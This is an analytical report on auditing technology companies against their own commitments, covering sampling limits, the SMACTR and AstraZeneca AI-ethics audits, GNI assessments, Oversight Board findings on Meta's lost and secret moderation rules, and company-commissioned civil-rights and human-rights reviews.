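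The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation they see. If the auditor misses half of them, perhaps because a forged court order looks real, the chance of catching a problem that affects 1% of cases with a sample of 299 falls from 95% to about 78%. A larger sample helps a bit, but not if the auditor is checking for the wrong thing.

### When the list leaves cases out

A more serious problem is that the formula only applies to cases on the list the auditor samples from. Suppose a company handled 10,000 police demands last year and mishandled 100 of them. The legal department logged 9,400 of the demands, and a night team recorded the other 600, all emergency requests, in a separate system. If 80 of the 100 mishandled cases are emergencies, only about 0.2% of the logged cases were mishandled. A sample of 299 from the log then has a little under a 50% chance of including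 a mishandled case, although the auditor believes the chance is 95%. If all 100 are emergencies, the auditor could read the entire log without finding any of them.

Financial auditors face this problem too. The PCAOB notes that a sample of recorded items can't reveal items that somebody left out. To find unrecorded debts, auditors start from later payments and check whether the company had recorded the bills, and to find unrecorded sales, they start from shipping documents. This evidence would exist whether or not anyone had recorded the debt or sale.

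For police demands, the auditor could start from the database's record of every time an employee exported a user's data, and look for each export in the log. The auditor could do the same with letters from police forces, the legal team's inbox and complaints from users, and could also ask about gaps in the case numbers. For moderation, the auditor could start from removed posts and look for the decision to remove each one.

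To check whether a company has listed all its internal guidance, an auditor can ask moderators to open the documents they used that morning, rather than asking the legal department for its manuals, and compare those documents with the list. The auditor can find others by checking which internal pages staff visit most, following references in the manuals, which often cite other manuals, and looking for real decisions that no listed rule explains. If ten moderators produce three documents that the company didn't list, the auditor should stop relying on the list. If they produce none, the list is probably close to complete, although no test can prove that.

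If the auditor can't find the paperwork for four of 299 disclosures, replacing them with four better-documented cases would bias the sample. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor considers whether counting the missing items as failures would change the conclusion and, if it would, looks for other evidence. The auditor also has to ask why the files are missing and whether the reason casts doubt on management's integrity.

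### Interviews, grades and the opinion

Interviews work best when the auditor asks people at different levels the same question. A vice-president may say that staff always wait for a court order, a team leader may say that they wait unless the police are in a hurry, and someone on the night shift may never have heard of the rule. All three may be answering honestly. The auditor should speak to junior staff without their managers present and ask what they do when the manual conflicts with a target.

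Auditors usually grade a failure by combining how likely it is with how much harm it would do. The UN Guiding Principles base the severity of harm on how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. The cause also matters, and the PCAOB asks auditors to consider whether an error came from misunderstanding, carelessness or fraud. Six disclosures by one confused trainee might be a minor finding, but a written instruction to answer emails from trusted agencies is probably a major one even if the sample contained no example, because it will produce violations for as long as staff follow it.

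The opinion should state the criteria, the period, the level of assurance and anything the auditor couldn't examine. If the company met the criteria apart from some limited failures, the auditor gives a qualified opinion that describes them. If failures occur throughout the system, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. If the company withheld too much, the auditor should decline to give an opinion. Under ISAE 3000, a shortage of evidence is not an acceptable reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance, so a company that refuses to open its emergency log can't ask for a less demanding audit instead.

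### Attempts to audit ethical principles

Researchers have tried to adapt this kind of procedure to AI. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed an internal audit that tests a product against the company's own AI principles before launch. Most of the group worked at Google. The method, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper describes such work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

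In the scoping stage, auditors confirm which principles apply and assess the product's likely social effects. They then map the people and systems involved and interview the developers. Next they use a checklist to collect the documents the developers should have produced, including descriptions of the data and the model's known weaknesses. They test the product with inputs chosen to make it fail, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. Finally, they compare the results with the principles and agree on fixes with the engineers.

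Raji and colleagues demonstrated the method on an invented consultancy with five principles and two invented clients. One client wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Even this seemingly harmless product threatened the privacy principle, because it would handle face data, and the fairness principle, because it would work less well for some groups. They suggested more varied training data and an opt-in screen. The other client wanted software to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. They thought the company might have to delay or cancel this project.

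The examples make the method clear, but they are not evidence that it would work in a real company with a launch deadline. Raji and colleagues also did not cover how a company should choose which systems to audit, and they had no general answer to how equal a system's performance across groups must be to count as fair.

Raji and colleagues also allow auditors to write missing documents or make the product team write them. This is useful to a company that wants a better product, but it would cause trouble in an audit of promises against guidance, where a missing rule is one of the things the auditor is supposed to find. An auditor who fills the gap should at least report it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that insiders are less independent, but justify using them because they have more access than outsiders, who can often test only a system's outputs.

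An outside firm gained internal access to the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for an ethics-based audit in late 2021. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) define this kind of audit as a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with moral principles or norms. They followed AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through the audit, and interviewed 18 people. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and a confidentiality agreement kept the auditing firm's name out of the study.

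AstraZeneca's board published its principles for data and AI in November 2020. The company then wrote a compliance document that broke them down, along with a more detailed online playbook for staff. Some parts of the breakdown were easier to test than others. The first line under "private and secure" was "We respect privacy and act in a manner compatible with intended data use". An auditor could use the second half of that line as a criterion if somebody had recorded the intended use of each dataset, but the first half is no more testable than the original principle.

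The auditors examined how AstraZeneca governed AI overall and then looked at selected projects in depth. They relied on interviews and sample documents, and asked open-ended questions rather than using a yes-or-no checklist. They did not examine code or data, or test any AI system's output, which surprised some staff. Even this fairly light audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

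According to the study, parts of AstraZeneca did not know that the compliance document existed more than a year after the board published the principles. Research staff tended to think of risk as risk to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts, so they could interpret the same instruction to manage risks differently. The compliance document also called for robust, inclusive datasets, but neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully determine what data outside vendors had used. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee replied, "I don't know to be honest." Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing decisions, because a company that audits only its own systems gives managers a reason to outsource the risky ones.

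The hardest problem was deciding what the audit covered. Some staff who ran large statistical analyses insisted that they weren't doing AI. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) recall "countless meetings" on the subject in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, a companion paper by AstraZeneca employees and the Oxford researchers. The company eventually gave up on an exact definition and listed examples. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test in a data analysis.

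This was a reasonable way to help staff, but it did not produce an inventory of AI systems. The auditors had to rely on the business to identify projects, which raised the completeness problem again, because managers asked to suggest projects will probably leave out embarrassing ones. Under the PCAOB's rule that every item should have a chance of selection, the auditors could not treat the chosen projects as representative. They could draw conclusions about those projects, but not about how often AstraZeneca as a whole kept its promises.

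Preparation may also have made the results look better. Managers talked to their teams about the principles because the audit was coming, and some staff worried that the preparations were becoming the main focus. This is a benefit if the audit is meant to improve the company, but an auditor who wants to find out how the company normally behaves should include cases from before the audit was announced. Mökander and Floridi studied whether such an audit was feasible and did not try to measure whether it changed how AstraZeneca's AI systems behaved.

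Both papers conclude that the main purpose of ethical metrics is to start discussion, not to decide whether a system is "ethical". That may suit a company trying to improve, but a member of the public who reads an audit opinion wants to know whether the company did what it promised.

The papers differ on how uniform an audit should be. Mökander and Floridi think compliance checks should be the same across the company, while open-ended risk reviews should vary between departments. The companion paper questions whether a large multinational can always audit every part of itself against the same substantive standards, and favors a common risk review that lets local managers justify their choices. Mökander and Floridi's approach is better for testing a published promise. A company that makes one promise to everybody makes it on behalf of every department, so the auditor should apply the same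 criteria throughout, even when reading sales contracts in one office and clinical data in another.

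## What have standing outside bodies found when they were shown internal rules?

AstraZeneca hired its auditors for a single engagement, but two other bodies see technology companies' internal material year after year. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of companies, civil-society groups, investors and academics, arranges assessments of how its member companies respond when governments demand user data or censorship. It completed four rounds of assessments without reporting that any company had failed. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and pays for, rules on individual decisions to remove or keep posts on Meta's platforms. It has repeatedly found internal rules that Meta left out of its public ones, including one that Meta had lost.

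### How GNI assesses a company

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human-rights groups, investors and academics. All three had faced years of criticism over China, where Yahoo had given the authorities account information that helped them convict the journalist Shi Tao and sentence him to ten years in prison.

Members promise to follow the GNI Principles on freedom of expression and privacy. If a country's laws fall short of international human-rights standards, a member should look for ways to avoid or reduce the resulting harm. The more detailed Implementation Guidelines describe how. When police ask for a user's messages, for example, the company should ask for a written demand that gives the legal basis, interpret it narrowly, and consider going to court if it looks unlawful. An auditor could easily turn most of that into criteria. But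 the Principles deal with pressure from governments, so they largely don't cover a company's own decision to let a chatbot flirt with a child.

Outside assessors examine each member company of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) every two to three years, under rules in the *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024). The company picks its assessor from a pool that GNI has accredited, and the two agree the price and timetable directly. According to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, assessors must follow a gifts policy and disclose possible conflicts of interest. For 12 months after the assessment, they can't take a job with the company or do GNI-related work for it.

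The first part of an assessment is the process review, a long questionnaire about the company's systems, policies and procedures. Most answers are short, and the suggested length for explaining how the company's board oversees its GNI commitments is 50 words. The company may write the first draft of most answers, which the assessor then checks by asking questions and requesting evidence. In later rounds, the report can reuse the old wording if nothing important has changed. This saves time, but an assessor who starts from the company's description may not think to ask about a procedure it omits.

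The second part consists of case studies, typically eight per company. GNI suggests that at least two concern freedom of expression, two concern privacy, and two test the company's due diligence. The company and GNI's civil-society, academic and investor members propose cases, and the company and the assessor then agree on the list. If they reject one of the outside members' cases, the assessor must name it in the report and explain why. AstraZeneca's auditors had no such safeguard against managers who suggested only their tidier projects. The company may also draft the case studies, although they should draw on original documents and interviews with the people who handled the case.

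The reporting period also limited which cases were assessed. For companies due for assessment in the second half of 2025, it began in October 2022, and cases from the 12 months before that could be included only by exception. Those 12 months included Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when governments were putting unusual pressure on technology companies.

Assessors see more than GNI members do, and members see more than the public. Assessors see confidential material, but they can include it in their report only with the company's permission, and the company reviews the draft twice. They must also state whether the company gave them enough information and describe any refusal that materially affected their work. GNI members then question the assessor at a meeting, where the assessor may not reveal confidential material beyond what is in the report and members may not try to obtain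 it. The public gets a summary in which GNI combines the cases and anonymizes most of them. There are good reasons for these limits, since a detailed account of how a company resisted a government could endanger its local staff.

A GNI committee, not the assessor, makes the initial finding on whether the company passes, and GNI's board, which includes representatives of member companies, makes the final one. To pass, the company must be making "a good faith effort" to follow the Principles, "with improvement over time". A company that mishandled several demands could therefore pass if it was honestly trying and its systems were getting better. If a company fails, the board can require corrective action, put it under special review and eventually expel it.

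### Thirty favourable findings

In April 2012 the Global Network Initiative (GNI, 2012) announced the first independent assessment of its founding companies, which covered policies and procedures for responding to governments. GNI staff usually treat the next round as the first. Aung (2024), in *Adapting GNI's Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations*, dates the first assessments to 2013/14, when assessors also looked at cases.

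| Round | Companies assessed | Companies that GNI's board found to be making good-faith efforts |
|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo | All 3 |
| 2015/16 | Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Yahoo | All 5 |
| 2018/19 | Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Millicom, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, Telia, Verizon Media, Vodafone | All 11 |
| 2021/22 | BT, Ericsson, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia, Orange, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone, Yahoo | All 11 |

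That makes 30 findings over four rounds, none of them against a company. In 2015/16 GNI still used the word "compliant", which it defined in its announcement as making good-faith efforts and improving over time (*The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Many readers would have taken the word to mean that the companies had kept the rules.

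The perfect record could have innocent explanations. Membership is voluntary, so companies that expect to fail can stay out, and companies that know an assessor is coming may fix their problems first. But the test is also easy to pass, and a finding that every member receives can't help a user choose between members.

The 2021/22 round of assessments is the best documented. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023), assessors read thousands of pages, interviewed 114 people and examined 88 cases. That is about ten interviews and eight cases per company, and some of the companies operate in dozens of countries.

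Eight well-chosen cases can reveal a good deal about how a company reasons. If staff sent three of the eight demands to the wrong department, the procedure is probably flawed. But even eight random cases would have only about a one-in-three chance of including a failure that affects 5% of demands, by the sampling formula given earlier. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) asks for difficult and instructive cases rather than random ones. It accepts that it can't determine whether a company acted properly on each of the thousands of requests the company receives every year.

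A fifth round is under way. Six companies completed assessments in 2025, according to *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026), and GNI will publish the results of the 2026 assessments, including Microsoft's, in 2027. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes what assessors found at the six companies, much of which concerns committees and reporting lines. For example, Google has moved its human-rights council into a larger compliance council, and Meta has put two senior executives jointly in charge, with a route for escalating problems to the chief executive.

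The recommendations to the newer members are more revealing. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, was advised to write standard procedures for responding to government demands in different countries, an example of what this report earlier called missing guidance. GNI praised the design of the "Digital Human Rights Playbook" at MTN, a South African telecommunications group, but MTN was advised to simplify the text and adapt it for regional staff who aren't experts. If staff find the playbook hard to read, they may be working from something else. Zoom was advised to create a human-rights function under a senior manager. These findings are useful, and a process review is a good way to reach them, but an outsider can't learn from them whether MTN's staff have given the police something they shouldn't have.

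GNI has also begun to let assessors rely on audits done by others. Aung's example is the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. This spares companies from answering the same question twice, but a mistake in the earlier audit can carry over into GNI's assessment. The guidance on when assessors may do this is confidential, which Aung attributes partly to concern for the safety of employees in repressive countries.

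### The 2013 surveillance disclosures

The greatest challenge to GNI's method came in June 2013, during its first case reviews, when newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and other companies. The companies denied giving the agency direct access to their servers. American secrecy law prevented them from telling GNI's assessors about the national-security demands they received, so the assessors could not examine those demands.

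The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group and a founding member of GNI, resigned that October because it no longer felt comfortable taking part without knowing what compromises the government was forcing on member companies. It also doubted that any audit of corporate practice, even an independent one, would uncover weaknesses that a government had created in secret. Later that month the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had been tapping the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. If so, the two companies' lawyers could have followed every GNI guideline while the agency copied the data.

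GNI regretted the resignation and argued for changing the law so that companies could at least publish how many national-security demands they received. When it released its findings on Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in January 2014, it acknowledged that secrecy had kept these demands out of the assessments. It still found that all three companies were making good-faith efforts.

GNI had a fair point, since an assessor can't require a company's lawyers to break the law. But an accountant who couldn't examine the largest item in the accounts would qualify the opinion, and GNI didn't qualify its headline finding. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global Network Initiative report on Google, Microsoft, Yahoo* reports the news under a title about good-faith efforts that doesn't mention the exclusion.

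In October 2016, after the Global Network Initiative (GNI) had found Yahoo compliant for a second time, Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email on behalf of US intelligence. Yahoo called the report misleading and said that no such scanning existed on its systems. If Reuters was right, Yahoo passed an assessment of its respect for privacy around the time it was searching all its users' incoming email.

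### The exception that Facebook lost

The Oversight Board began taking cases in 2020. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask it to review a decision about a post, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board's ruling on the post is binding. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must respond to but doesn't have to adopt.

The Oversight Board's most useful case for an auditor concerns Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that Turkey, the US and the EU classed as terrorist. Turkey has imprisoned him on the island of Imrali since 1999. Facebook, as Meta was then called, had put him and the PKK on its list of dangerous individuals and organisations, and its public rules banned praise or support for anyone on the list. This account follows the Board's *Öcalan's isolation*.

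The case began on January 25, 2021, when an Instagram user in the US posted a picture of Öcalan and wrote that it was time to talk about ending his isolation in prison. In the caption, the user encouraged people to discuss the inhumanity of solitary confinement and suggested protests, hunger strikes, legal action, reading groups and memes. The user didn't mention the PKK, call for Öcalan's release or endorse violence.

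Facebook's software flagged the post, and on February 12 a moderator removed it for calling for support of Öcalan and the PKK. The user appealed. Facebook replied that it couldn't review the decision because the pandemic had reduced its capacity, but a second moderator did review it and agreed with the first. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which selected the case.

While preparing a required justification for the Board, Facebook found an internal instruction it had written in 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's imprisonment. The instruction allowed users to discuss the conditions in which a listed person was being held. When Facebook moved its moderators to a new review system in 2018, it "inadvertently" failed, in its words, to transfer the instruction. The policy team responsible for the rules had not received it either. A copy remained in an annex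 to the training materials, where moderators were unlikely to find it during normal work, and the reviewer in this case did not have access to it.

Facebook restored the post on April 23, but by June 29 it still had not put the instruction back into the moderators' guidance.

Both moderators had apparently followed their working guidance, so retraining them would have achieved nothing, and measuring how often they agreed with each other would have produced an excellent score. Facebook had a written instruction from 2017 that dealt with the problem correctly, but it did not reach the moderators. An auditor who compared the archived instruction with the company's commitment to free expression would have found no contradiction.

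Secrecy made the mistake last longer. If the exception had been public, a Kurdish user whose post Facebook removed in 2018 could have cited it. The Oversight Board made this argument. It understood the company's worry that people might use detailed rules to get harmful posts past moderators, but considered it unacceptable to keep key exceptions from users. It also held that the post it reviewed didn't count as support even without the lost instruction.

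The Board then tried to find out how much damage the mistake had done, but learned very little. Facebook said it was "not technically feasible" to determine how many posts moderators had removed while the instruction was missing. It did not collect error rates for individual rules within the policy, or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance. It had separate error rates for human moderators and automated decisions, but refused to share them, saying the Board did not reasonably need them to decide the case.

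The Board concluded that Facebook was failing to respect users' right to a remedy, contrary to its own human-rights policy. Its 12 recommendations included restoring the instruction at once and training moderators on it, checking whether Facebook's software had learned from three years of wrong removals, and publishing the results of the company's search for other lost policies. A classifier trained on moderators' past decisions can keep repeating their mistakes after the company has corrected the manual.

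### Public rules with private definitions

The Board had already found a similar problem in one of its first decisions, in January 2021. A user had posted a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, and said it was meant as a criticism of Donald Trump. Facebook removed the post. The company told the Board that it treated a quotation attributed to a dangerous person as support for that person unless the user made clear otherwise. This presumption wasn't in the public rules, so the user could not have known that the post needed a disclaimer. The Board overturned the removal and asked Facebook to publish definitions of "praise", "support" and "representation".

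Facebook added definitions that June. But when the Board compared them with the moderators' guidance in the Öcalan case, it found that the internal definition of a "call to action in support" was still missing. The update also did not tell users which exceptions applied.

In a 2023 case, Meta used a secret rule in a user's favor, leaving up a Facebook post that asked for donations of medicines to Sri Lanka during its financial crisis. The post broke the public ban on requesting pharmaceutical drugs, but an internal allowance let Meta depart from the letter of a policy to respect its spirit. The Board agreed with the result but objected to the secrecy, because users who didn't know about the allowance couldn't ask for it or tell whether Meta applied it equally.

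In both the Öcalan and the Sri Lankan cases, the confidential rule was more lenient than the public one. An auditor who looks only for stricter internal rules would miss this kind of gap. The secrecy still mattered because a company that can grant exceptions in private can use them to favor its friends.

### Cross-check

Meta gave some users special treatment under a programme called cross-check. When a listed user's post seemed to break the rules, Meta gave it extra review before removing it, and usually left it up in the meantime. The lists included politicians, celebrities and business partners. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, based on documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied.

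The Board had not discovered this itself. Facebook didn't mention cross-check when it asked the Board to rule on Donald Trump's suspension earlier that year. When the Board asked about it afterwards, Facebook replied that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. After the *Journal*'s report, the Board said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Meta then asked the Board for an opinion on the programme.

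Meta told the Oversight Board that its cross-check programme advanced the company's human-rights commitments by preventing mistakes in moderating important posts. In an opinion published in December 2022, the Board found that Meta had structured the programme more directly to satisfy business concerns. Decisions about posts by users on the cross-check list took more than five days on average. In 2019, a famous footballer posted intimate images of a woman without her consent, and tens of millions of people saw them before Meta took them down. Meta let him keep his account, although its normal penalty was to disable it.

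The Board also found that Meta had not shown that it tracked whether cross-check led to more accurate decisions. This undermined the company's main defence, which was that the system prevented errors. A second review is reasonable for posts of public importance, and a journalist in a dictatorship might badly need one, but Meta should know whether these reviews reduce mistakes.

Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations fully or in part. It refused to publicly label the accounts of listed politicians and business partners, so other users still can't see who gets the extra review.

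### What Meta does with the Board's advice

Meta's next large policy change got little outside scrutiny in advance. In January 2025 the company ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. In April the Board said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not published what human-rights due diligence, if any, it had done. The UN Guiding Principles call for such due diligence before a major policy change. The Board asked Meta to assess the effects of the changes and report on them every six months.

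GNI's assessors took a much more favorable view of Meta's procedures. According to Anjum, Meta's human-rights team has a comprehensive due-diligence framework with formal thresholds that trigger assessments. The two accounts are compatible because GNI praised the design of the procedure, while the Board was asking what had happened on one occasion.

In December 2025 the Board said that Meta had implemented 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the Board had made over five years. That is a respectable figure for non-binding advice, but it counts a recommendation to translate a policy into another language the same as one to reveal who is on the cross-check list, and companies tend to accept the easier ones. The Board's tracking system separates changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information from those it only reports having made. An auditor would treat only the demonstrated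 changes as evidence, and would still want to test some of them.

The Board's independence has limits too. Meta funds it through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take this money back, but it decides whether to add more. Meta also chose the first co-chairs, who helped it choose the other original members. The Board has still ruled against Meta often, and sometimes harshly, so the funding doesn't seem to have made the Board timid about individual posts.

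The Board's dependence on Meta for information is a more serious weakness. The Board can't search Meta's systems, and it learned the scale of cross-check from a newspaper. Meta decides how fully to answer the Board's questions, and someone inside the company has to realise that a document is relevant, find it and hand it over. To its credit, Facebook did this in the Öcalan case, even though the document was embarrassing.

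### Reviewing a process and tracing a case

If an outside assessor had reviewed Facebook's rules on dangerous individuals in 2019, staff could have shown them a public policy, a manual, a training course and an appeals procedure with a second moderator. The assessor might well have praised these. But the 2017 exception was missing from the manual, and an assessor who had never heard of it would probably not have noticed. Facebook found the exception in 2021 because it had to explain the wrongful removal of a single post to someone who could ask further questions.

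GNI's assessors also trace cases, but companies propose them from their own records, and civil-society groups propose them from incidents they have heard about. Neither would be likely to propose the case of an unknown Instagram user with one deleted post. The Board receives complaints directly from people who think Meta was wrong, so the company has less influence over which mistakes come up.

A body that starts from complaints can't establish how common a mistake is. In 2023 the Board received almost 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, on cases it picked partly for their importance. One case was enough to prove that Facebook had lost a rule. To find out how many posts the loss affected, somebody would have had to re-judge a sample of removed posts about listed prisoners. The Board had no power to do that, and Facebook didn't offer to.

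Complaints also can't reveal harm that the victim doesn't know about. Users can see that a post has disappeared, but they may never find out that a company has quietly given their messages to the police, and if they don't know, they can't appeal to a body like the Oversight Board. Only an assessor with access to the company's own records could find such a case.

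## What have reviews commissioned by the companies themselves found?

Companies sometimes give a hired outsider access to their records. The company chooses the reviewer, agrees on the question, pays for the review and usually decides what to publish. Some reviewers have still criticised Facebook severely. But Meta published only its own summary of a review about India, and Microsoft's first review of its work for the Israeli military cleared the company less than three months before journalists published evidence to the contrary.

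| Subject | Reviewer | Dates | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and civil rights | Laura Murphy and the law firm Relman Colfax | 2018–2020 | Two updates and a final report |
| Facebook in Myanmar | BSR, a consultancy | 2018 | The full report |
| Facebook in India | Foley Hoag, a law firm | 2020–2021 | Its own summary |
| Meta on Israel and Palestine | BSR | 2021–2022 | BSR's findings and a response |
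| Google and civil rights | WilmerHale, a law firm | 2021–2023 | WilmerHale's report |
| Microsoft and the Israeli military, first review | Microsoft and an unnamed law firm | To May 2025 | A statement |
| Microsoft and the Israeli military, second review | Covington & Burling, a law firm | August 2025 to June 2026 | A message to staff and a summary |

### The civil-rights audits of Facebook and Google

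Facebook hired Laura Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union, in May 2018, after civil-rights groups and members of Congress had pressed for an audit. With a team from Relman Colfax led by Megan Cacace, she was to assess how Facebook's policies and practices affected civil rights. According to Murphy and Cacace's *Civil Rights Audit Final Report*, Murphy spent the first six months interviewing more than 100 civil-rights organisations, whose concerns informed the choice of subjects. Facebook cooperated with the audit (Relman Colfax, 2020). Because it was a private engagement, the auditors could not compel Facebook to provide anything it preferred to withhold.

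Some of the auditors' most useful work was on the wording of rules. Facebook banned praise and support for white nationalism in March 2019, but the auditors pointed out in their update that year that the rule applied only to posts using the terms "white nationalism" or "white separatism". A moderator who followed it exactly would leave up a post that supported the same ideas without using those terms.

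In their final report, in July 2020, the auditors condemned Facebook's "vexing and heartbreaking decisions", including leaving up posts by President Trump that "clearly violated" its policies on hate, violence and voter suppression (WGBH, 2020). They also objected that Facebook exempted politicians from fact-checking and was too reluctant to adopt strong rules against misinformation about voting.

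Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the auditors about the Trump posts. He had argued that the public needed to see the most notorious one, which said that looting would lead to shooting, because it was a warning about the use of state force. He and the auditors had read the same rules and posts, but nobody had agreed beforehand on criteria that could settle the matter, so Facebook was able to keep its own reading. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, wrote in *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (Sandberg, 2020) that the audit had profoundly affected the company, but she didn't promise to adopt every proposal. Facebook did hire a vice-president for civil rights in January 2021.

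Google conducted its audit much more quietly. Its parent company, Alphabet, hired the law firm WilmerHale in September 2021, after Democratic lawmakers and civil-rights leaders called for an independent auditor. In April 2022, while opposing a shareholder proposal for a racial equity audit, the company disclosed that it had retained a WilmerHale lawyer "to inform our work and program development" but didn't mention that a review was under way, according to The Washington Post's *Google Releases Civil Rights Review, Caving To Years Of Pressure* (2023). The Post revealed the review on March 3, 2023. Hours later, Google added the report to the bottom of its human-rights page "without fanfare", according to AllSides' *Google releases civil rights review, caving to years of pressure* (2023).

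WilmerHale's question was also gentler. According to its *Report On Google Civil Rights Audit* (2023), the firm examined how Google "seeks to" foster a diverse workplace, how its products "seek to" safeguard civil rights, and how the company "seeks to" support civil-rights principles in society. A reviewer can answer such questions by describing programmes, without finding out whether they work. WilmerHale recommended improvements, and Reuters' *Civil rights audit at Google proposes better tackling of hate speech, misinformation* (2023) highlighted those on hate speech and misinformation. WilmerHale also recommended involving more native speakers when writing rules on election misinformation for different countries. This is good advice, but it doesn't show how often Google had broken its existing rules.

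WilmerHale had also advised at least two technology companies when they sold themselves to Google, according to a news article reposted by Entireweb. A law firm that makes money from deals with Google has reasons to stay on good terms with it, although representing the sellers doesn't make the firm loyal to Google.

### Myanmar in full, India in summary

Facebook commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy that advises large companies, to assess Facebook's effects on human rights in Myanmar. Beginning in August 2017, the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. UN investigators said that people had used Facebook to spread hatred against the Rohingya. About 20 million of Myanmar's 50 million people were on the platform.

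BSR worked from May to September 2018, using a method based on the UN Guiding Principles. The contract terms were better than usual. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) discloses that Facebook funded the work but BSR kept editorial control. Facebook published the whole report that November. Warofka (2018), a Facebook product policy manager, summarised the main conclusion as "we weren't doing enough" before 2018 to stop people using the platform to stir up division and incite violence, and said that Facebook agreed.

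Critics thought BSR had been too soft. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on an international law blog, called the report "anodyne". It argued that the press had treated the report as a confession, perhaps partly because of Warofka's note, although the findings gave a different picture. As an impact assessment, BSR's report was also designed to identify harms, not to reconstruct what moderators' instructions had said in 2017.

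Outsiders can verify two changes that followed. Facebook adopted a separate human-rights policy in March 2021, as BSR had recommended, and it gave UN investigators data it had preserved in 2018, according to a later update to Facebook (2018).

Meta handled the India assessment very differently. Foley Hoag worked on it from 2020 to 2021. In August 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook's head of public policy in India had opposed applying the hate-speech rules to a politician from the ruling party, partly because doing so might damage the company's business there. A reviewer with access to the relevant emails could have tested this allegation that staff were failing to follow guidance for commercial reasons.

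Human-rights groups that had spoken to Foley Hoag later accused Facebook of trying to narrow the draft report and delay its release. In July 2022, Meta published a summary of the assessment, a few pages long, in its first annual human-rights report. According to the summary, Foley Hoag had noted that Meta's platforms could be connected to serious risks caused by other people, including hatred that incites violence. The assessment did not examine accusations of bias in content moderation. Meta withheld the full text, citing security risks. Those risks are a reasonable ground for removing names and identifying details in a country where critics of the government can face arrest, but it is harder to see why they ruled out publishing the law firm's own executive summary, which one participant suggested.

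### Meta's moderation of Israeli and Palestinian posts

Meta did let a reviewer examine bias in another conflict, after the Oversight Board asked for it. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Board recommended an independent examination of whether Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts, including automated moderation, had been unbiased, and said the conclusions should be public. Meta hired BSR and asked for "rapid" due diligence instead of a full impact assessment so that work could begin quickly, according to Meta (2022). The report didn't appear until September 2022.

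Using internal data, BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed Arabic posts at a higher rate than Hebrew ones, and had left up more Hebrew posts that broke the rules. One cause was that Meta had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR also discovered why Instagram had hidden the hashtag for Al-Aqsa, the mosque in Jerusalem, which outsiders could not have learned by looking at Instagram. A contractor's employee had copied terms from an American sanctions list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group, and put the mosque's name on a block list.

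BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their right to non-discrimination, among other rights. It found unintentional bias but no intentional bias. In a joint statement reproduced by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the report's publication but called Meta's censorship "constant and deliberate". BSR's evidence doesn't settle whether the bias was deliberate, because a company can leave a known imbalance in place without anyone recording an intention to discriminate.

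BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta agreed to implement 10 and partly implement four, and promised to assess whether six more were feasible, according to *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, by Miranda Sissons, Meta's director of human rights (Sissons, 2022). It declined to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should affect moderation. Lawfare reported that Meta preferred to rely on its own lawyers.

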